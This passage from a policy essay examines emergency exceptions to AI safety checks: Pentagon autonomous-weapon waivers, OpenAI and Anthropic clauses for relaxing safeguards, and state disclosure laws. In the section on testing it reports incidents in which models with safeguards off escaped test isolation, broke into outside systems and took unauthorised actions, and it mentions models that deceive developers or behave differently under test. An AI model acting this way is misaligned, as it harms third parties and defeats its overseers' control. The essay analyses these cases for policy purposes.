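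A waiver sets aside only the two senior reviews, and the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review still apply. This is a sensible way to divide the work in an emergency, because engineers can go on testing without waiting for three officials to meet. But it works only if someone else reads the results. For the larger programmes, this is mainly the job of the department's operational test office. The department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

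Very little is publicly known about how the department has used the waiver, or even the ordinary review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming". Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, and Just Security knew of no reports that it had authorised offensive ones.

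The public cannot tell whether any deputy secretary has granted a waiver, or how long a normal review takes. The exception is hard to judge without knowing the review time, because officials will seldom need to skip a review they can finish in two weeks but may often need to skip one that takes a year.

The department's public statements do not help much. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The term normally means that a person selects each target or group of targets. The directive set up its review for weapons that can work without that selection, so the official was either describing current practice or misdescribing the policy.

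### The duty to notify Congress

Since fiscal year 2026, the secretary of defense has had to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, according to the copy of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. It goes to the congressional defence committees in unclassified form, though the secretary can put details in a classified annex. The requirement also applies to waivers under any directive that replaces the current one.

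A 2023 law already requires the department to notify the committees of changes to the directive within 30 days. A 2024 law requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys, including those with waivers. Under the new duty, Congress should learn of a waiver within weeks instead of waiting for the next yearly report.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, identify a gap in reporting after the first notice. The secretary must state the waiver's expected duration but need not tell Congress if it runs longer, or give regular updates if it has no end date. They warn that an old waiver might not appear in the yearly reports, so it could continue for years without Congress looking at it again.

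The military also does not have to explain in the notice what replaced the review. A committee could learn that troops urgently needed a new drone without learning whether anyone had tested it, how it performed, or which reviewers objected. The law does not require a follow-up report on accidents. Because the notice comes after the decision, the military may have used the weapon for weeks before Congress learns of the waiver.

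The public may never see the notices, because unclassified documents are not automatically published. The military has good reasons to keep some details from an enemy, but the number of waivers granted each year would reveal very little about any weapon. Civilian agencies already publish how many of their secret AI systems have waivers.

### The Barrier Removal Board

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), a second name for the Defense Department since September 2025. He told the department to eliminate "blockers" to rapid experimentation and fielding. His list included testing, evaluation and certification, contracting rules, and the security approvals that software needs to run on military networks.

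The memorandum orders the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements, which come from the department's own policies rather than an act of Congress. The board can also refer obstacles to more senior officials for immediate resolution. Hegseth told staff to approach risk tradeoffs and other subjective questions "as if we were at war".

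The memorandum also says that the department should be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The 30-day goal applies to much more than weapons. One project aims to give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff, and another develops AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks.

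Of the six parts of an emergency exception, the memorandum specifies only the scope and half of the trigger. It specifies who decides but not what must have gone wrong first. The board does not need to find an urgent threat, so it could waive a requirement that merely slows down a project. The memorandum does not require a substitute check, a record of each waiver, an end date or a later review, though the board may have internal rules on these points.

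The memorandum is stricter with officials who refuse to share data. Officials who turn down a request from the department's chief AI office must justify the refusal to the under secretary within seven days. The memorandum sets no such deadline for explaining why the board waived a test.

The board's authority could overlap with Directive 3000.09, which is a policy, not a statute. Read literally, the memorandum would let the board waive the directive's testing rules, which the deputy secretary's waiver leaves in place. The memorandum could also be read more narrowly, because it does not mention the directive, and the directive names the deputy secretary as the one who grants waivers. Congress might not have to be told of a waiver by the board, because the notification duty covers waivers "under" the directive and the department could argue that the board acts under the memorandum.

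The under secretary for research and engineering also has two roles that can conflict. The under secretary reviews weapons under the directive and must be willing to refuse any that are not ready, but is also responsible for the board, which involves clearing obstacles and receiving monthly reports on how quickly projects are moving.

The administration has also written a tighter exception, for AI suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, directs national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy. Part of that policy is that no company should be able to switch off an AI system the military depends on. Agency heads may set up a process for keeping an offending company where national security requires it, but each exception can last no more than a year.

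| Part | Waiver under Directive 3000.09 | Barrier Removal Board | Keeping a supplier under NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The deputy secretary accepts that there is an urgent military need | The board decides; no emergency needed | The relationship is necessary for national security |
| Scope | Senior review before development and fielding | Any non-statutory requirement that blocks AI projects | The duty to end the contract |
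| Substitute check | None, though testing and legal review remain | None | Measures to reduce risk, and closer oversight |
| Record | Notice to Congress within 30 days | None specified for waivers | Written report to two presidential advisers within 30 days |
| End | None, but the notice must give an expected duration | None | One year at most |
| Later review | None specified, though yearly reports go to Congress | None | None specified |

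An agency head who keeps an out-of-favour supplier must therefore meet a deadline and sign a report, but a board that waives a safety test may not have to do either.

### Whether delay is the greater risk

Hegseth justified this by arguing that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how reliably an AI system does what people intend. He also argued that models are improving so quickly that the department cannot use ones that are months or years old.

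Rivals appear to be moving fast. Just Security describes a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find and strike targets without an operator, even when jamming cuts its radio link. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. A spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force, quoted in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), rejects "a slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a fast-moving threat.

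Drone defence is probably the Defense Department's best case for waivers, since soldiers can die while officials wait for a signature. But Directive 3000.09 already exempts many of these weapons from senior review, because they shoot at equipment, defend people and have an operator who can stop them. The department could speed up their approval further without loosening the rules for weapons that target people or choose targets far from any operator.

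The general argument is weaker because the harm from delay varies so much. Waiting a month for a better drafting assistant does little harm, but the same wait for a working missile defence could lead to deaths. In his memorandum, Hegseth tells staff to assume that delay is the worse option before they know which case they have. A race with no foreseeable end also cannot justify a temporary exception, because the conditions for returning to normal never arrive.

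A faulty weapon can also cause delay. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead an ally to restrict American use of its bases or airspace. He added that an enemy might trigger such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the military had fielded too quickly. These scenarios are speculative, but they mean that skipping a test does not reliably save time.

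The 30-day target for new models is hard to reconcile with the assessments Congress has asked for. Under the 2026 defence law, the department has until June 2027 to produce a standard way of assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Developers release new models several times a year, so troops could use several generations of them before the first round of assessments is finished. The deadlines are arguably too slow, and a standard test that fits within 30 days would serve both the department and Congress better, but it has to be designed first.

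Another objection is that the department is gaining power to waive rules while losing the people who would know when to use it. Retirements, buyouts and job cuts have reduced its purchasing workforce. Deciding when it is safe to waive a rule takes more expertise than following it, so a department that relies on waivers needs more experienced staff. Hegseth also ordered new AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", which leaves the department to manage risks that a supplier's own restrictions might have limited.

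The department could reasonably reply that fewer staff make every review slower, so it has to concentrate on the checks that matter most. A central board could help by identifying which rules cause the most trouble and need rewriting. To do that, it would need a record of its waivers and people who can tell useful tests from pointless paperwork. The planned cut to the operational test office would make those people harder to find.

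### The review of the directive and the next defence bill

In NSPM-11, Trump also ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year afterwards. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly. But the memorandum also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which suggests that the White House wants the changes to speed up deployment.

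Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week later with six questions, including how the new version would prevent attacks on friendly forces. He had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he also thought Congress should pass a law requiring human judgement over the use of force.

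The update was still pending in late July, and the department appears not to have publicly announced a new version by early December. It could still have met the deadline by issuing the update without announcing it. If so, the 2023 law required it to inform the defence committees by early October.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). This version would give the department a year to revise its autonomy policy and would require procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for each use of force.

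The House version would also extend the policy to AI that helps plan operations or recommend targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would fill a large gap, because a review limited to weapons would not examine such tools, which US forces used heavily in the 2026 war with Iran. Early in that war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because of outdated data, though nobody has shown that AI caused the mistake.

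The Senate committee's version, finished on 10 June, goes further. It would write the existing review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a database of failures and near misses. Weapons would have to record the data and logic they used to select targets. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Putting the review into law would stop the Barrier Removal Board from waiving it, because the board can waive only non-statutory requirements. The Senate text does not mention the deputy secretary's waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues say this leaves it unclear whether that waiver would survive.

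Removing the waiver would be risky. If the law allowed no exception for a weapon that could save a besieged unit, officials would be tempted to label the weapon semi-autonomous or break the law. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could put the policy into law, keep a way to waive parts of it, and add a sunset clause of one or two years so that it has to revisit the rules. Congress could also require a new notice whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration.

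In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to add safeguards to the bill. Neither committee had decided what should happen to the waiver, and the final law may differ considerably from the committee versions.

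## Exceptions in AI companies' own safety policies

Many of the checks on a leading AI model come from its developer's own policy, and the developer can write exceptions into that policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each had to decide what to do if a competitor is less careful.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI that could help kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

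OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements in an area if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

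These conditions are fairly demanding, but the clause has no end date, and OpenAI does not promise to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to use the clause, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group whose members the company's leaders appoint. The leaders can also act without the group, although the board of directors can reverse their decision. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it.

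Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's safeguards less visibly. Whenever the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models. A careless release by another company could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary review, and OpenAI has not promised to announce anything in such reviews.

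The clause was apparently still in force in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was coming, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version.

That post also announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level, for cyberattacks. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI paused some work in August, when it could not rule out that Astra would reach that level. So the rule had some effect, but OpenAI also writes the standard for resuming development.

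### Anthropic's conditional commitments

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026, which is closer to repealing a rule than to writing an exception. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

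Anthropic still makes some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" AI, meaning AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or is dramatically accelerating AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will also delay until it matches them.

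This leaves out the most worrying case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for highly capable AI, based on what it expected from future models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models twenty days later so that safety and security work could keep up. Anthropic's written commitments do not clearly require that pause, so the company may have been more cautious than its policy requires, and it could presumably end the pause whenever it chooses.

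Anthropic can also depart from safeguards it has already described. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and says it will either follow the safeguards in it or report noteworthy departures, generally in the next report. Since a report need not cover the 30 days before publication, the public could learn of a departure about seven months after it happens. US agencies, by contrast, must report a waiver of AI safety practices within 30 days. Anthropic also says it should make a strong attempt to stop lasting changes from significantly increasing risk. This does not cover temporary changes, and the policy does not limit how long a temporary change can last.

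Anthropic has a stricter procedure for what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models exist anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must approve the Risk Report.

| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | What the company must publish | Does the safeguard return? |
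|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a less careful rival | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | An announcement, and evidence that its safeguards still exceed the rival's | No provision |
| Anthropic: departing from safeguards it has described | None | Not specified | Noteworthy departures, generally in the next Risk Report | No provision |
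| Anthropic: marginal risk | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic relies on the small size of its own contribution | The board and the Trust, if the argument plays a major role | A comparison with rivals, the benefits of going ahead, and its efforts to warn the public | No provision, but later Risk Reports must repeat the analysis while Anthropic relies on it |
| Anthropic: ending a delay it began while ahead | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Not specified | No separate notice | Only if it regains a clear lead |

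Both companies can also change their policies. Anthropic's board must approve each change after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. A company that can rewrite its policy every month or two has little need for an exception, though some of the changes tightened oversight, such as one that let the Trust request outside reviews.

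In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This condition was broader than OpenAI's clause because it required no particular event and no announcement. The company has since revised the document twice, most recently as the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). An analysis of that version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes a higher security standard but calls the new governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

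### Can competition count as an emergency?

Ordinary competition between AI companies would fail the legal test that British buyers had to meet in 2020, which required the events behind the urgency to be unforeseeable. OpenAI described the possibility of a careless rival in its April 2025 policy, and Anthropic writes that the situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. A company that has written down the danger cannot later claim it was unforeseeable, just as a Scottish authority could not when it ran short of de-icing salt for a second winter.

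The buyer also must not have caused the urgency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive accepts that a leading company "also accelerates the field" (Amodei, 2026). No single company created the race, but each leading company contributes to it. Competition also has no obvious end, so an exception based on it could last indefinitely.

A particular release by a rival might qualify as an emergency. If a rival published the weights of a model that could break into hospital networks, hospitals might need an equally capable tool within days to find their weak points first. That need could be sudden, and it would not be OpenAI's fault. But the legal test allowed only what was strictly necessary, which here would mean giving the tool only to the hospitals and the people who protect them. OpenAI's clause has no such limit, so OpenAI could lower the safeguards for every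 user.

The companies could object that a test for spending public money is the wrong standard for a voluntary policy. Britain's newer purchasing law does allow exceptions for foreseeable emergencies, but a minister must declare the emergency publicly and get Parliament's approval. Neither company needs anyone outside it to agree that a rival has been careless, although Anthropic's Trust provides some independence.

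Recent events also suggest that competition leaves companies more room for restraint than the emergency argument implies. OpenAI slowed Astra and Anthropic paused its releases while both had strong rivals. But Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. A company further behind might find these burdens harder to bear.

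### Whether one company's restraint reduces the risk

The companies' best reply is that the total risk matters most to the public. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. On this view, a company that sticks to its safeguards in all circumstances could leave the world less safe.

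The argument is most convincing for deliberate misuse. A criminal will look for the model that refuses least, so once a capable model without safeguards is available, strict safeguards on other models prevent less harm.

This argument is weaker for accidents, because a company's model can escape its controls whatever its rivals do. Suppose, for illustration, that two companies' models each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a year. The chance of at least one disaster is just under 4%, and it falls to 2% if one company pauses. Pausing would fail to reduce the risk only if it nearly doubled the other company's chance of causing a disaster.

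That could happen if the remaining company relied on its rival's safety research or sped up to take its customers. Amodei also argues that a leading company can raise other companies' standards. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. But if companies copy one another's good practices, they may also copy a decision to relax safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless rival only partly prevents this, because every careful company could keep that promise while lowering its safeguards to just above the rival's. Preventing that would depend on OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

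### Safeguards switched off for testing

Companies also remove safeguards to test a model. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, so testers need a version that rarely refuses. OpenAI's framework calls for using such versions, and Anthropic describes the practice as standard in cybersecurity tests. Testing is a good reason for an exception, though not an urgent one. The substitute check is to isolate the model from real systems while its safeguards are off.

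In 2026 that substitute failed several times. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models, running with reduced safeguards, had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and got out of a test environment. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

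Nine days later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported finding three similar cases in its own records, and it added a fourth in September. Its models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. In Anthropic's September account, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting signs that their surroundings were real.

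According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the misconfiguration was in a third party's test environment. Anthropic's log of policy changes shows that in 2024 the company planned to vet partners before adjusting safeguards for them, and called this vetting a "compensating control". Vetting can establish only that a partner is trustworthy and has a good purpose, so someone has to test separately before each run that the partner has set up its network correctly.

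The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, again with the cyber safeguards off, so the model was never isolated. It took unauthorised actions against a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Testers therefore cannot rely on the model's own judgement in place of isolation.

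Anthropic found the break-ins only by going back through its test records. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company's first search, by AI agents, covered 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. A wider search of 481 million found no others. A method that missed one case in four could have missed more, so the independent investigation Anthropic has agreed to is especially useful. METR, which evaluates AI models, will have access to transcripts and staff, who may share confidential information with it.

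OpenAI has changed how it isolates models. Under the measures it announced in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A fast model can do a lot in 35 seconds, but with the automatic stop, one wrong setting should no longer give a model internet access unnoticed.

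### What California and New York require companies to disclose

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company therefore breaks the law if it quietly drops a safeguard its framework requires.

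The law does not require a separate notice when a company uses an exception already in its framework, so a loosely worded framework carries less legal risk than a strict one. A promise to announce each use, like OpenAI's, would be binding if the company included it in the framework it publishes under the law.

But that framework may not be the company's best-known safety policy. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, which applies "relevant parts" of its approach to the legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses those requirements in separate documents. A company that breaks its voluntary policy therefore does not automatically breach SB 53. Companies still must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, which should deter them from claiming to use a safeguard they have abandoned.

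SB 53 does not specifically require companies to disclose that they have switched off safeguards for a test. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but the public does not see these summaries. These developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Most kinds of incident on the law's list involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so the break-ins Anthropic disclosed probably did not qualify. OpenAI's case is less clear, because the list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

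New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline will help only with incidents that meet the legal definition. If a misconfigured test lets a model into a stranger's network without hurting anyone, the incident may still become public only if the company chooses to disclose it.

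## How to build an emergency exception to an AI safety check

Rules for buying masks are an imperfect model for AI because the mistakes do different damage. A bad mask contract mainly wastes money, and a government can sometimes recover part of it, though Britain recovered little. Nobody can reverse a death that happened because a program underestimated the danger to a patient, or retrieve instructions for making a weapon once a model has produced them for a user. A developer can also send a faulty update to every user in an afternoon, much faster than lorries can deliver faulty masks to hospitals.

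In other ways AI mistakes are easier to correct. Unwanted masks and gowns take up space until someone destroys them, and the UK Anti-Corruption Coalition says at one point over 500 lorry loads a month were going to the incinerator. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in minutes. The software can also record every use as it happens, while officials had to piece together the history of PPE contracts from old emails.

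Both advantages depend on preparation. A hospital that has moved its nurses to other work cannot switch off the program that replaced them without causing a new emergency. Logs are useful only if engineers recorded the right things. A list of a program's predictions doesn't show whether they were correct unless someone links it to the patients' outcomes.

### What skipping a check is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on what happens after the exception. Suppose the full check of an AI system takes 30 days and a short check takes three. Each day of earlier use is worth £1 million, so starting after the short check gains £27 million. But there is a 5% chance that the system has a defect that only the full check would find, and that defect would do £10 million of damage a day.

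If testers continue the full check while the system runs, they find the defect on day 30, after it has done £270 million of damage. At 5%, the expected loss is £13.5 million, which is less than the £27 million gain, so the exception is worth using. If they drop the full check and nobody notices the defect until the end of the year, the damage lasts 362 days and the expected loss is about £181 million. The gain is still only £27 million, because a sound system would have been running from day 30 anyway.

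| After the short check | Gain | Expected loss | Chance of a defect at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers finish the full check and stop a defective system on day 30 | £27 million | £13.5 million | 10% |
| Nobody does the full check, and a defect lasts until day 365 | £27 million | £181 million | About 0.75% |
| A defect causes one irreversible harm of £1 billion before day 30 | £27 million | £50 million | 2.7% |

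In the last row, continuing the tests makes no difference because the result comes too late. Only a check before use, or a limit on what the system can reach, would reduce that £50 million. But good monitoring helps a great deal when damage is gradual. If it reveals the defect after five days, the expected loss in the first row falls from £13.5 million to £2.5 million.

Using the system in a tenth of the places cuts the gain and the gradual damage by about the same proportion. A smaller launch therefore improves the balance of benefit and harm only if those places need the system most, or if the limit stops one failure from becoming a catastrophe.

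The arithmetic can also justify risking irreversible harm. If earlier use were worth £5 million a day, the £135 million gain would exceed the expected loss. But the people who gain may not be the ones who would suffer. The 5% is also a guess, and anyone who wants the system has a reason to guess low.

### Writing the exception in advance, or breaking the rule openly

Legal scholars disagree about whether to write emergency exceptions at all. Their debate mostly concerns terrorism and detention without trial, but it applies to any rule that people may feel they have to break.

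*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) argues for writing the exception beforehand and making it hard to extend. The government could act alone for a week if the legislature was in session, or for at most two weeks if it was not. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority of legislators approved it for another two or three months. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

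Because the required majority keeps rising, a smaller and smaller minority can end the emergency. A government that will soon need its opponents' votes has a reason to use its powers carefully, but also a reason to hide abuses. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees. These parties would also nominate three candidates for each chair, and the majority would pick one.

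Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, prefers to leave the rule without an exception. He argues that an official who believes that only breaking it will prevent a disaster should break it, admit this publicly and accept the risk of punishment. The public then decides, usually through its representatives, whether to approve the act. His hardest example is a police force that tortures a suspect to find a bomb. He would keep the ban on torture absolute, even though he expects the police to break it in such a case.

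Gross's historical example is milder. In 1799 George Little, an American naval captain, seized a Danish merchant ship on presidential orders that went further than the law allowed. The Supreme Court held him personally liable in 1804, and Congress later paid his damages without making the seizure legal. Gross thinks uncertainty about forgiveness is useful, because officials who cannot count on it will break the rule only when they think it really matters. He also fears that an exception written into law will spread to ordinary cases.

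Gross's approach depends on officials confessing and on the public being willing to punish them. He concedes that the US government now almost always pays the damages when a court holds its officials liable for violating someone's constitutional rights. The British Treasury's refusal to approve PPE spending after the fact was a similar test, and it had few consequences for the people who had placed the orders. Gross also discusses the objection that a government that breaks the law teaches everyone else to do the same.

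Ackerman accepts that emergency rules can become normal but thinks the right voting rules can reduce the danger. Vermeule (2011), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, takes the opposite view. One difficulty is that a legislature too frightened to refuse a government new powers may also be too frightened to insist on an 80% vote. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, distrust talk of leaving the constitution behind in a crisis, even when the stated aim is to protect it. Ackerman himself says his scheme suits occasional attacks but would not survive years of continuous violence. This seriously limits its use for AI, because companies and governments describe competition as a permanent emergency.

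For most AI checks, Ackerman's approach is still the better starting point. People can foresee that a hospital or a power company will one day want a system before its tests are finished, so they can set the terms calmly beforehand. Gross's approach requires an identifiable person who admits breaking the rule and whom the public can punish, but voters cannot remove a company's engineers. His approach is still useful for the few checks that should have no exception, because it realistically describes what happens if somebody skips one anyway.

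### Who declares the emergency

Whoever wants to skip the check should not be the one who declares the emergency. Ackerman describes a Roman version of this rule. The republic's two chief magistrates, the consuls, could appoint a dictator in a crisis but could not choose themselves, so they had little reason to exaggerate the danger. Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none stayed beyond the six-month limit. Ackerman calls the model clever, but his own scheme lets the government declare the emergency for the first week or two. He thinks it would be odd to replace a country's leader during a crisis, but that objection does not apply to a regulator deciding on a single AI system.

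Rome is weak evidence for a modern regulator, but the British cases from 2020 are consistent with the Roman example. Health buyers judged for themselves whether the need for PPE was urgent enough to skip a competition, while a hospital that wanted an unapproved ventilator had to convince the medical devices regulator that there was no alternative. For AI, the sector's regulator could play the same role. It should have to confirm specific facts, such as that people are being harmed now and that no tested system would meet the need.

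The regulator should also record whether the applicant caused the urgency. If hospital managers put off testing for a year, refusing the exception would mainly punish their patients. The regulator could grant it and refer the managers' conduct to the later review.

This requires people who understand AI to be on call at all hours, which is expensive. A stronger objection is that an outsider decides more slowly and knows less than those dealing with the crisis. The regulator can avoid much of the delay by deciding while testers run the short check, which takes three days anyway. If even three days is too long, the operator could start without approval, under a temporary permission that lapses after 72 hours unless the regulator confirms it. That is safer than Article 46 of the EU AI Act, which lets police who start first continue until the authority refuses.

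An independent regulator can still make a bad decision, as the FDA did with antibody tests.

### Checks that nobody may skip

Some checks, such as naming the person responsible, declaring conflicts of interest and making sure the logs work, take so little time that urgency is no reason to drop them. Others should stay because they guard against irreversible harm. For instance, a developer should test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon before publishing its weights. As the calculation showed, finishing such a test after release may be too late.

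The break-ins during AI companies' tests in 2026 add a less obvious item to the list. Before every run that relies on isolating a model whose safeguards are off, testers should have to confirm that the model is cut off from the internet, however urgent the test.

An absolute rule will probably block something useful one day. Gross would add that officials facing a catastrophe will ignore it, so the rule may only lead them to lie. Ackerman still keeps many extreme measures off limits even in an emergency. A short list of absolute bans is also easier to defend than a long one.

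A narrower measure can often meet the need. For example, a developer could give hospitals' security teams access to a hacking model on its own servers instead of publishing the model's weights. If no narrower measure exists, someone may still break the rule in the way Gross describes, but without a promise of forgiveness.

### A short check tested beforehand

A short check invented during a crisis is likely to miss things. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) blames the High Priority Lane on a "fundamental lack of readiness" and notes that nobody had stress-tested the emergency buying plans. Hallett recommends publishing minimum specifications for pandemic equipment in advance, with an easy guide for buyers. She also wants regulators to plan for more testing capacity, and governments to include emergency buying in their pandemic exercises. Sanchez-Graells would add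 a temporary arrangement for independent experts to confirm promptly that buyers have done the prepared checks.

AI testers can run the short check on dozens of older systems whose defects the full check has already revealed. Mask buyers could not easily run such a test. Suppose that 20 out of 100 systems have a serious defect, and that the short check catches 15 of them and passes all 80 sound ones. Of the 85 systems that pass, five are defective, or about 6%. A figure like the 5% in the calculation should come from a test like this. If the short check catches only half the defective systems, 10 of the 90 that pass are defective, or 11%. That is above the 10% at which the exception stops being worthwhile, even if the full check continues.

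New models fail in new ways, so experts have to spend time updating the short check even when there is no emergency to justify the work. Developers may also train their models to pass a test they have seen, so the testers need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

A model that behaves differently when someone is testing it is harder to deal with. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn of this possibility in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND. It is a good reason to compare test results with what the system does in real use, but not a reason to prefer either the full check or the emergency one, since it would undermine both.

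A short check that lets through one defective system for every 16 sound ones is good enough only when waiting would be very harmful, so the full check is still needed outside emergencies. Sometimes a short check will be good enough in ordinary times too, and the regulator should then shorten the check for everyone.

### Logs and publication

The operator should publish a short notice of each exception, and the system should keep a detailed log automatically. The notice would name the system, the missing check, the person responsible and the expiry date. The log would record the version of the software, each result and what the user did with it.

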